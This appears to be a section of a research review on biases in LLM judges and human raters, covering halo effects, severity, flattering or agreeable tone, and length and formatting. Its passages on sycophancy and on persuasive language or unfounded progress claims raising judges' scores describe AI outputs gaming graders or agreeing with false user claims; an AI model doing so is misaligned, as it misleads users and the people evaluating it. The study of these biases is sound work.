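### Twelve LLM judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli preregistered the main analyses, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The August 2026 audit covered 977 Brazilian practice essays in Portuguese and 1,400 American school essays in English. The twelve judges came from four developers and ranged from cheap models to Claude Opus 4.6. Each judge scored every essay three times, except for one judge that became unavailable before it could score the English essays.

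On the Portuguese essays, which have five criteria, the judges' residual halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For comparison, Sunkavalli used trained human raters who had scored two sets of the English essays trait by trait, and their residual halo averaged 0.148. The judges' average was 0.116 higher, slightly above the preregistered threshold of 0.10.

That comparison mixed different essays, languages and criteria. Sunkavalli then had the LLM judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to all the scores for each set. This reversed the result:

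| Comparison | LLM judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays and criteria | Mean 0.264 (0.15 to 0.49) | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| Same essays and traits, set 7 | Median 0.19 (0.07 to 0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays and traits, set 8 | Median 0.37 (0.27 to 0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No LLM judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. But the same human scores produced very different halo figures in the two analyses, so the measure depends heavily on which other raters are in the model. This is likely because, with only two human raters, the estimate of an essay's quality includes much of each rater's own impression, whereas with eleven LLM judges added, that impression counts as a departure from the panel. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison wasn't preregistered and came after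 the first result was known. LLM judges' scores do show residual halo, but there is no credible evidence that they show more of it than trained people's scores.

### Severity and version changes

The judges differed much more in severity. On the Portuguese exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 scored essays an average of 30 points above the human reference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. Yet all twelve judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so a developer who chose a judge by its correlation would not notice these differences in severity.

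Severity is the starting point *a* in the earlier model of grades. It doesn't change which answer scores higher when the same judge scores both, but it matters when a grade must pass a threshold or when scores from different judges are combined. It is also easier to correct than halo. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. The remaining error is specific to the judge and the essay, and averaging repeated calls doesn't remove it because a judge that misreads an essay tends to misread it again.

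A new version of a judge can differ in severity from the old one. All five version changes Sunkavalli examined shifted severity, by 19 to 133 points. A simple check is to score the same 20 essays with both versions and compare the results. In resampling tests, this caught four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays.

Such a check would not reveal a change in halo. Amazon's Nova Lite scored essays 148 points below the human reference and its successor scored them only 23 below, but residual halo rose from 0.25 to 0.49. Between the two Llama generations, residual halo fell from 0.38 to 0.16.

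### One criterion per call

An LLM judge that scores a whole rubric in one reply has its earlier scores in context when it writes each later one. A developer can prevent this by requesting each score in a separate call. Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive judges on 125 of the Portuguese essays. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a decrease. The test was small and not preregistered, but the reduction is large.

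Less halo does not necessarily mean more accurate grades. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026) compared grading criteria in separate calls with grading the whole rubric at once. It used three inexpensive LLM judges and nine sets of human-graded material, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. The study measured agreement with the human grades, not halo. The two procedures were about equally accurate in 16 of the 27 comparisons, and 7 were inconclusive. Two favoured separate calls and two favoured the whole rubric.

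The two results favoring the whole rubric are more reliable than the others, since only they remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Both came from a set of essays by English learners, where scoring the whole rubric raised accuracy by 5.9 points for one judge and 6.1 for another. Both judges had been marking these essays too harshly and became less harsh when they saw the whole rubric, which may explain some of the gain. The gain was also uneven, as the first judge's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion.

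These results are compatible with Sunkavalli's. If the criteria are really correlated, an overall impression contains information about each of them, and a judge that ignores it may lose about as much as it gains. Separate calls make more sense when a developer needs to know which criterion an answer failed, or suspects that an irrelevant feature is driving the overall impression. Rao and Callison-Burch needed 4.9 times as many calls to score criteria separately, but the cost was only 1.2 to 1.8 times as high. A rubric can also group related criteria in one call as a middle option.

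### Ratings with nothing to check against

Halo should be strongest when a grader has little besides a general impression. Rilke and Sliwka (2026) came close to that situation in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, where they asked GPT-5-mini, an older OpenAI model, to rate the chief executives of S&P 500 companies given only the person's name, the company and the year. They told the model to give a 1 to the worst 20% of these executives, a 2 to the next 20%, and so on up to 5, but it gave a 1 to about 0.2% and a 2 to 3.4%. When it rated five executives at a time, the share with a 1 rose only to 0.8%.

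This is leniency rather than halo, because each executive received only one rating, so a general impression had no other ratings to spread to. Human managers also rate leniently, and Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this from human writing, which tends to be polite about leaders. But LLM judges aren't lenient in general. Eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve judges scored the Portuguese essays more harshly than the human reference.

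The model was less lenient when it had better evidence. Rilke and Sliwka had it rate job applications that they had generated at five known levels of quality. When given five applications at a time and the same instructions about what percentage should get each rating, it roughly matched those percentages. In a third study, it rated workers on a typing task, given each worker's score on one of ten pages and the average and spread for all workers. Its ratings followed the instructions well even when it rated one worker at a time. Human raters with the same information gave ratings 9.7 points higher on a 100-point scale when the rating determined the worker's bonus, but the bonus did not affect the model's ratings.

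The instruction to use the whole scale worked only when the model had something to apply it to. An instruction to ignore tone may have the same limit. A judge with a reference answer can check the facts against it, but a judge without one may have little to rely on except its overall impression.

### What halo could do for a cheerful answer

If LLM judges have a halo, a cheerful or polished answer could gain on accuracy as well as on tone. The earlier model of grades can be written for a single criterion:

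accuracy grade = a + b(accuracy) + h(general impression) + error

Here h is how strongly the general impression affects the accuracy grade. Cheerfulness doesn't appear in the formula, but it still raises the accuracy grade if it improves the general impression.

If a cheerful tone also raised accuracy ratings, the weights in a rubric would be misleading. Suppose accuracy counts for 90% of the total and tone for 10%, and a cheerful rewrite with the same facts gains 2 points on tone and 0.3 on accuracy. The total rises by 0.47 points, and 0.27 of that comes from accuracy. If a developer then removed tone from the rubric, the cheerful rewrite would still gain 0.3 points.

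Those figures are invented, and none of the studies above measured this effect in LLM judges. Sunkavalli showed that an LLM judge's scores on different criteria rise and fall together more than the model of essay quality predicts. But nobody edited the students' essays to sound more enthusiastic or look tidier, so we can't tell from the audit where the shared impression came from. It could have started with something relevant, such as a strong argument that also raised the grammar score. Nisbett and Wilson did vary warmth, but their raters were people, as were the students in the lecture experiments that Marsh and Ware reanalysed.

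Displayed effort and enthusiasm plausibly have some effect on an LLM judge's accuracy scores, but the size of that effect is unknown. Researchers could measure it by changing an answer's tone, keeping its content the same, and comparing the scores.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call might reduce the effect of displayed enthusiasm less than it reduces halo effects in general. Separate calls stop a high score for tone from influencing the accuracy score that follows it, but the judge still reads the whole answer in each call, including the cheerful opening.

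## Enthusiastic and agreeable tone

"Great question, and you're right to worry about undercooked chicker!" is enthusiastic, warm, flattering and agreeable. Most studies of tone measure some mixture of these qualities, but an answer can have one without the others. For example, it can kindly correct a mistake or curtly endorse one. Enthusiasm is excitement about the subject or the task. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions. Flattery praises the reader, and agreement endorses something the reader has said.

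When people vote on answers, they favour enthusiastic ones and, more weakly, agreeable ones, but these votes come from ordinary conversations in which tone and quality may vary together. Experiments that edit an answer's tone are rarer. In the most relevant one, LLM judges strongly favoured a mixture of flattery and agreement, but people did not. There is little evidence on how warmth alone affects grades. Most studies of warmth have measured whether people trust warm chatbots and whether those chatbots are accurate.

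### Tone in Arena's votes

By April 2025, newer models on Arena seemed more emotionally expressive than their predecessors. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues examined whether this helped the models win. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the chatbot's tone in each conversation, using five labels from very negative to very positive. The prompt told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject itself was cheerful. "Positive" meant friendly, supportive and slightly cheerful, and "very negative" covered anger, sarcasm and strong dismissiveness.

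The table shows how often an answer with the tone in the row beat an answer with the tone in the column.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

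Very positive answers beat negative ones 78% of the time and neutral ones 64% of the time. Most of the advantage over neutral answers comes from being positive at all, since merely positive answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time.

These are raw win rates, so a cheerful answer may have won because a better model wrote it. To separate tone from the strength of the model, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended Arena's earlier correction for length and markdown. The regression has roughly this form:

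log(P / (1 − P)) = s_A − s_B + g_1(x_A1 − x_B1) + g_2(x_A2 − x_B2) + …

P is the probability that model A's answer beats model B's, and s_A and s_B are the models' strengths. Each x is a feature of an answer, such as its number of emojis or whether its tone is very positive, and each g is that feature's effect, estimated from all the votes. The adjusted ranking orders the models by s, which predicts which model would win if both answers had the same style. Suppose A wins 60% of its matchups with B, so the left side is 0.41, and A's more cheerful style accounts for 0.10 of that. The difference in strength is then 0.31, and A would win about 58% of matchups between answers in the same style.

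This correction lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental, a version of Llama 4 that Meta had entered on Arena, and raised the ranking of Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style.

The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, a difference of about 0.054. When Chen, Chiang and colleagues left length and formatting out of the regression, the difference was 0.088. So nearly two fifths of the apparent advantage of a very positive tone disappears once the regression accounts for cheerful answers being longer or more heavily formatted. The coefficient for length was 0.238, far larger than any for tone, though the comparison is loose because it depends on how the features are scaled. The coefficient for emojis was very slightly below zero in both regressions, so voters don't seem to have been rewarding emojis themselves.

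Surprisingly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65%. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suggest that some users ask for abuse ("Roast me") and reward a chatbot that provides it. Some very negative answers may also have won because they were right, if the label often picks out answers that firmly reject a false premise. For example, the very negative sample that LMArena published with the analysis replies to a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. It says that this never happened and that the question is nonsense.

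The sample for "negative" scolds the user for including an unnecessary detail and then gets a riddle wrong. The riddle describes a girl with three brothers who each have two sisters, and the sample answers that the girl has seven sisters instead of one. The neutral sample also fails its task, which was to write a sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the last. A few samples can't establish averages, but these illustrate why we can't determine from the win rates how much of the preference is for tone. Voters who rejected the riddle answer could have disliked the scolding or noticed the mistake.

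The regression solves only part of this problem, because it accounts for each model's average quality but not for why the same model is cheerful in one answer and flat in the next. A model may well sound cheerful when it can do what the user wants and flat or dismissive when it refuses or gets stuck. Chen, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that positive tone may go with better answers. Li and colleagues hoped to test length and markdown in randomised trials, which would be the right way to study tone too. Until someone runs such a trial on tone, the 64% is an estimate of c + bd in the earlier model of grades, with c unknown.

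### Agreement in preference data

A preference for agreement is more worrying than one for cheerfulness, because the user may be wrong. After OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, a common explanation for sycophancy was that people prefer answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three sets of human comparisons. Arena's votes come from people judging answers to their own prompts. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, and the researchers converted these choices into pairwise comparisons.

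An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, first identified each claim the user made and assessed how well supported it was. It then placed the answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. For example, if a user says he has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism, an answer that calls the science "complex and still debated" counts as inappropriate agreement, even though it never says he is right. The opposite error, inappropriate pushback, is challenging a claim that didn't need correcting.

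The "gap" columns below show the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer alone had the property, or had it to a greater degree, minus the same percentage for the rejected answer.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Agreeableness gap | Inappropriate agreement gap | Inappropriate pushback gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 | −2.5 |
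| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 | −4.1 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 | −0.7 |

Preferred answers were more agreeable on average in all three datasets, but the effect was modest. When two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and on Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was justified, since preferred and rejected answers differed far less in inappropriate agreement than in agreement overall. Arena's voters also avoided unwarranted contradiction more than they favoured unwarranted agreement. People who reject answers that wrongly contradict them will appear to prefer agreeable answers in such data, even if they aren't gullible.

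Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether these results depended on their choice of judge by having two other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, regrade most of 30,823 pairs from Arena and HH-RLHF. They also report results from both models for Community Alignment. Every judge found a positive agreeableness gap in every dataset: 8.6 to 10.2 points in Arena, 7.1 to 10.6 in HH-RLHF, and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. But any two judges agreed only 54% to 61% of the time on which answer in a pair was more agreeable, or whether they were equal, so the direction of the average gap is much more reliable than the label on any particular pair.

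The judge probably flagged slightly too many answers. On 299 answers labelled by three of the researchers, it matched the majority label 92% of the time, and in all 24 disagreements it had flagged an answer that most of them considered acceptable. The absolute rates of inappropriate agreement are therefore less trustworthy than the gaps between them.

The averages also hide differences between kinds of claim. When the user had made a false claim about a moral or interpersonal matter, the agreeableness gap was 23.4 points on Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's voters seem to have wanted support in these cases even though their claims were false. But when Arena users made a false claim and showed they were open to correction, the gap was −3.5, so they slightly preferred the answer that challenged them. A developer who trains on Arena's votes without separating these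 cases would be mixing quite different preferences about agreement.

### Flattery and LLM judges

The votes can't show what happens when an answer's tone changes but its content doesn't. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes closer by using counterfactual edits. The researchers wrote 100 prompts that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art isn't just lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model rewrote an answer to each prompt so that it agreed with the user and complimented them, then rewrote the result to remove the flattery. The study compares the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite with the original, so that a judge can't favour one version merely because a model polished it.

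Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the flattering version about half the time. The LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, a large difference even with a margin of about ten points either way on the human figure. The reward models chose flattery about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, so the similar rate doesn't mean they had learned what people like.

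This is the best evidence on whether graders overreward an agreeable tone, but it has weaknesses. The edits add praise and agreement together, so we can't tell which the judges liked. The flattering version may also be worse in other ways. In the published example, an answer about exercise gains a compliment on the user's insight but loses its reference to research. If that happened often, the judges were rewarding flattery despite the lost content, and some of the people who rejected the flattering version may have been reacting to that loss. The judges are also old models, and newer ones could behave differently.

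Some LLM judges appear to give empathy a lot of weight, which is closer to warmth than to flattery. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare about 50,000 pairs of answers overall and on 87 attributes, and estimated how much each attribute influenced each judge's overall choice. Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than correctness. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute.

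For factual accuracy, however, that agreement fell to 64%. If a judge's ratings of correctness are noisy, a regression will underestimate how much correctness affects the judge's preferences and assign some of the missing weight to attributes that tend to accompany it, possibly including empathy. The result for Gemma is a reason to test that judge with edited answers, but it doesn't yet prove that Gemma would prefer a kind, incorrect answer to a curt, correct one.

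A judge's instructions may also turn a preference for warmth into a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 twenty scenarios, each with a sycophantic and an appropriate answer, and asked which answer a judge who strongly prioritised some value would prefer. For empathy, courtesy and supportiveness, Claude chose the sycophantic answer in 18 of the 20 scenarios, compared with 11 for safety. The researchers had searched for values that would favour sycophantic answers, and Claude was predicting another judge's choices, so the results are weak evidence of how common the problem is. They suggest that a developer who asks a judge to reward supportive answers should specify whether an answer can be supportive while telling someone they are wrong.

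### Warmth, trust and accuracy

Experiments on warmth have mostly measured what people believe about a chatbot rather than how they would grade it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), about 400 people received answers that were either warm or neutral, and either drew on their background or didn't. People noticed the warmth, but neither their emotional trust in the assistant nor their trust in its competence differed significantly between conditions. Warm and personalised answers also did no better than neutral and impersonal ones on the study's measure of persuasion.

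That seems to conflict with the finding by Yazan and colleagues that people agreed more with a warm chatbot when it was wrong. The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral chatbot's answers, so the facts and sources stayed the same. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the subject further. However, the opening is flattery and the answers also contained emojis, so the effect may not come from warmth alone. The studies also measured different things, and a person can say that she trusts two chatbots equally but still go along with the friendlier one when she isn't sure of the answer. Similarly, in the halo experiments, students whose ratings depended on an instructor's manner mostly denied that it had influenced them.

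The evidence leans slightly towards warm answers being less accurate, so accuracy is not a good reason for graders to favour them. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the chatbot's side of real conversations in a warmer style, trained five models on the result, and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the test. Warmth training raised the rates by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 8.6 points on medicine and 7.4 points on average.

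The warm models fell further behind the originals, by 11.9 points, when the user expressed sadness along with the question. When the user stated a false belief (for example, asking for the capital of France and adding that it is probably London), the gap was 11 points. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

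Ibrahim and colleagues also partly answer the objection from Shi and colleagues that the training data, not the warmth, does the harm. They trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. So training on these conversations did not by itself make those models much worse. But Shi and colleagues left the tone alone in their control, while a cold rewrite makes answers direct and concise, which might improve them and hide some damage from the data. Both groups could be right about the models they trained.

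The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, except for the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who checked only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

When a grader compares a warmth-trained model with its original, d in the earlier formula is negative, because more warmth goes with less accuracy. A careful grader who couldn't check the answers should therefore take off a little for warmth. The deduction should be small because, if the original model is right 80% of the time and the warm one 73%, knowing which model wrote an answer is much less useful than looking up the fact. These experiments also don't imply that the warmer of two answers from the same model is more likely to be wrong.

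### How the workplace predictions fare

The interview studies suggest that praising one's own work should raise a grade slightly more than praising the reader. No experiment seems to have tested both kinds of praise on human graders using the same answers. For LLM judges, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive language can raise the scores of wrong mathematics solutions, and that flattering the judge tended to work less well than vouching for the solution. This fits the interview findings, though an LLM scoring mathematics is very different from an interviewer meeting a candidate.

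Another prediction was that praise would sway people grading their own conversations more than it swayed annotators or LLM judges. The part about LLM judges looks wrong, because *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that they favoured flattery far more than human annotators did, even though the compliments weren't directed at the judges.

The half about annotators may be right, but the evidence concerns agreement, not praise. Overall, the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF favoured agreeable answers slightly more than Arena's users did, which counts against the prediction. The predicted difference does appear when the user's claim is high-stakes. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the agreeableness gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. A user describing a real quarrel with his sister may want to hear that he was right, while a crowdworker imagining the quarrel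 has less reason to mind the truth. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that answered them.

Tone should also matter more where answers are hard to check. The preference data give this some support. For contested claims, on which informed people disagree, the agreeableness gap was larger for moral and interpersonal matters than for factual ones in all three datasets (19.6 against 7.8 points on Arena, 14.7 against 9.8 in HH-RLHF, and 3.3 against 1.1 in Community Alignment). But the larger gap could also reflect taste, since people may want more sympathy on moral and interpersonal matters. Contrary to the prediction, unverifiable claims about the user's own actions had smaller gaps than valid ones, although valid claims deserve more agreement anyway. A better test would add the same cheerful opening to answers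 of varying difficulty and compare the effect on their accuracy grades.

Even then, how hard an answer is to check depends partly on the grader. Everyone in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues could search the web, but some people checked everything and others never did. Their existing trust in chatbots predicted how often they checked better than anything about the answers did. For someone who never checks, a fact that takes ten seconds to look up is as hard to judge as a long technical report.

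## Length, formatting and visible care in written answers

Length mattered far more than tone in Arena's votes. But as with tone, a grader who prefers longer or tidier answers could be responding to the display of effort or to better work.

People and many LLM judges still favour longer answers, but some judges don't, and several reward models tend to favour shorter ones. Longer answers deserve some of this preference, because what makes a model write more can also make it write better. There is less evidence on visible care, but in one test identical text won 57% of its votes when it appeared on screen gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once.

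### Early findings and Arena's style control

Researchers noticed early on that LLM judges prefer long answers. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews this work and cites a finding that GPT-4 systematically chose long answers even when they were wrong. It also cites the explanation that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. Length is still an unreliable sign of quality, because models tend to use more words when they are less certain, and their wordier answers are often less accurate.

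In 2024 Dubois and colleagues introduced length-adjusted win rates for comparisons by LLM judges, and Arena began correcting its ranking for length and markdown. *Does style matter?*, the LMSYS post by Li and colleagues announcing Arena's correction, gives the size of each effect. Arena's regression measures the difference in length as a share of the two answers' combined length, so 20 extra tokens matter a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and hardly at all between answers of 500 and 520.

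| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Most of the apparent preference for lists disappeared once the regression included length, while the coefficient for length barely changed. Voters seem to have liked long answers, which often contain lists, more than the lists themselves. With the full correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

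### Votes since 2025

Voters still prefer longer answers. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed 80,205 votes cast between February 2025 and May 2026 on compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French government. Using a regression that compared votes on the same pair of models in the same month, they estimated that an answer twice as long as its rival was about 10 percentage points more likely to win than one of equal length.

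*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined about 137,000 votes from the same site and put formatting, length and vocabulary into one ranking model. Many of the associations overlapped, and the two most stable were with bold type and varied vocabulary. In the 2024 regression on Arena votes, bold type had the smallest coefficient. The sites' different voters and languages may partly explain the conflicting results, but a feature's coefficient also depends on which other features the regression includes. Neither regression accounted for whether the answers were correct.

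### Models urged to try hard

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, made models write both more and better. They gave seven models four kinds of writing task, each framed as a competition in which a win would fund a healthcare programme at a children's hospital. They wrote two prompts for each task, identical except that one ended with an appeal to make the greatest possible effort. Three LLM judges compared the two outputs without seeing the appeal. Excluding ties, they chose the output from the prompt with the appeal 76.8% of the time on average.

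| Task | Urged version won | Extra words | Quality measures that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 84.0% | 17 | Depth of argument, coherence |
| Grant abstracts | 80.6% | 14 | Average of seven criteria |
| Reports on technical incidents | 80.7% | 66 | Detail about impact, analysis of how staff detected the fault, concrete next steps |
| Chinese-to-English translation | 61.8% | No notable change listed | Fluency, clarity of structure |

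Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assessed quality without being shown which prompt produced each output. The improvements in the table ranged from 0.27 to 0.68 standard deviations.

So the judges' preference was at least partly deserved, and a preference for longer outputs doesn't prove bias. In the earlier model of grades, the appeal raised both the signal and the quality, so a judge with c = 0 would still have preferred the longer essays. In translation, the judges favoured the urged version even though its length barely changed.

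It is harder to say how much of the preference was deserved, because no person graded the outputs and the model that assessed quality could have scored length or unusual words as depth. For essays and incident reports, the judges' choices were more closely associated with word count than with any of the quality measures listed. This could mean that the judges gave length some undeserved credit, or that the quality measures were noisy.

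In some datasets, length and quality are almost impossible to separate. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared outputs designed to differ in quality. Always picking the longer output would have identified the better one 99.3% of the time, whereas the human judges picked the better one 66.9% of the time. The judges clearly weren't choosing by length alone, but it would be hard to tell from their votes how much length influenced them. Generating a longer version of the weaker output doesn't fully solve the problem, because lengthening it may also change its quality.

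### Adding length without adding quality

*Judging the Judges* ran a cleaner test on 50 pairs of answers, padding one answer in each pair with words that added nothing, so that it was about 2.8 times as long as the other. The score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The markdown score is calculated the same way for formatted and plain versions of the same content.

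| LLM judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With so few pairs, the two negative scores for length could easily be chance, but GPT-4o and Claude showed no sign of rewarding padding. All five judges did reward completeness, choosing the complete answer at least 88% of the time when the other was cut off partway. Claude's results show that a judge can be indifferent to padding and still strongly favour markdown, so developers need to check for each preference separately.

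*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared LLM judges with human annotators in several languages. When the annotators called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. A tie is only a rough guide to equal quality, since the longer answer may have been slightly better in ways the annotators didn't notice or care about.

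The judges in *PRIMEAPE* also differed in how much they favoured longer answers. GPT-4o-mini favoured them 11.3 points more than people did, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about 2 points less. People were not neutral about length themselves, and in Hindi they preferred the longer answer 85.6% of the time when judging relevance.

Some reward models favour concise answers over long ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems, using a language model to rewrite solutions at two or three times their original length. Four of the five did better when the correct solution was concise. The largest gap among these four was in a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI, which was right 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. The fifth, built on an older language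 model called DeBERTa, was right 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. A developer who penalised long answers on the assumption that every reward model favours them could make a model that already favours concise ones worse.

Shortening text can lower its grade even when the meaning stays the same. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models rate how relevant passages were to a search query. Summarising a passage consistently lowered its rating, while expanding one raised low ratings but could lower high ones. Changing sentences between active and passive voice made no systematic difference, so the judges weren't simply reacting to any rewrite. The passages were search results, though, not chatbot answers, and only another language model checked that the summaries kept the meaning.

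### Ratings of verbosity

LLM judges' ratings of a model's verbosity closely track its word count. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 answers from 25 models. Three LLM judges rated all the answers on five traits, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. Across the 25 models, average answer length correlated with the judges' verbosity ratings at 0.87 and with people's at 0.44.

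This measured verbosity rather than quality. Verbosity meant unrequested elaboration, such as disclaimers and preambles. Calling a long answer verbose may be a criticism, so the finding doesn't show that the judges would give long answers better grades.

Even for verbosity, the difference between judges and people is probably smaller than it looks. The human ratings were noisy, with an estimated reliability of 0.31, and noise weakens correlations. Dividing the human correlation of 0.44 by the square root of 0.31 gives about 0.79, a rough estimate of what it would have been with perfectly reliable ratings, and this is close to the judges' figure.

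Contreras also had the judges rate responsiveness, a trait more closely related to being a good assistant. Those ratings correlated only weakly, at 0.16 at most, with length, markdown and exclamation marks. So a judge can be very sensitive to length when rating wordiness without length affecting every other rating it gives.

### What people say they value

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, an October 2026 study by the *Worth the Wait?* team, compares what people say they want from an AI model with what they reward. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important various attributes of an answer were to them, on sliders from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 89.6 and factual accuracy 88.7, while reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54.2. Participants then held a median of six conversations each, in which up to four models answered the same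 opening prompt and the participant rated every answer.

Chen and colleagues measured twelve text features. Seven were stand-ins for attributes in the survey, such as similarity to the prompt for helpfulness, and numbers and capitalised words for factual content. The other five, including length, formatting and refusal language, covered things that were not in the survey, and they explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven stand-ins. Length had the strongest association with ratings, and similarity to the prompt came second, at 3.69 points per standard deviation. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with ratings 2.14 points lower.

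People who said an attribute was important to them did not, on average, give detectably more weight to its stand-in. This was in large part because the stand-ins measured the attributes poorly. Participants who prioritised an attribute did give higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it, so stated priorities predict something about people's ratings, but not how much they reward length.

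Length may have affected ratings by making answers seem more factual. Participants tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, while the density of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to that perception. The study didn't measure correctness, so it is unclear whether participants overrated longer answers or whether those answers contained more facts.

Participants' reasons for choosing an answer closely matched the attributes they perceived in it but had little to do with its measured features. Like the students in Nisbett and Wilson's study, participants may not have known what influenced them. Their requests for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, were a better guide to how much they rewarded length than their explanations were.

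The association with length was 1.68 points stronger in conversations about controversial topics. That fits the prediction that display matters more when an answer is hard to check, but a controversial topic also takes more words to cover fairly. The median answer in the dataset was only 57 words long, so people who preferred a full paragraph to a couple of sentences in 2023 wouldn't necessarily prefer three pages to one now.

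### Waiting times and visible work

Nobody seems to have repeated Kruger's experiments, which varied the stated hours of work, by telling some graders that a language model's answer took ten seconds and others that it took ten minutes. The effort heuristic is therefore little tested here, and most of the evidence comes from studies of how long people wait and what they see while waiting. For web agents (models that carry out tasks on websites), *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that unfounded claims of progress affected LLM judges much more than careful-sounding accounts of the work, which had little effect.

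A short wait can make answers seem more thoughtful. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used GPT-4o for creative or advice tasks, each with a randomly assigned wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every answer began. On a seven-point scale, their ratings of thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers slightly more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding and trust did not differ detectably.

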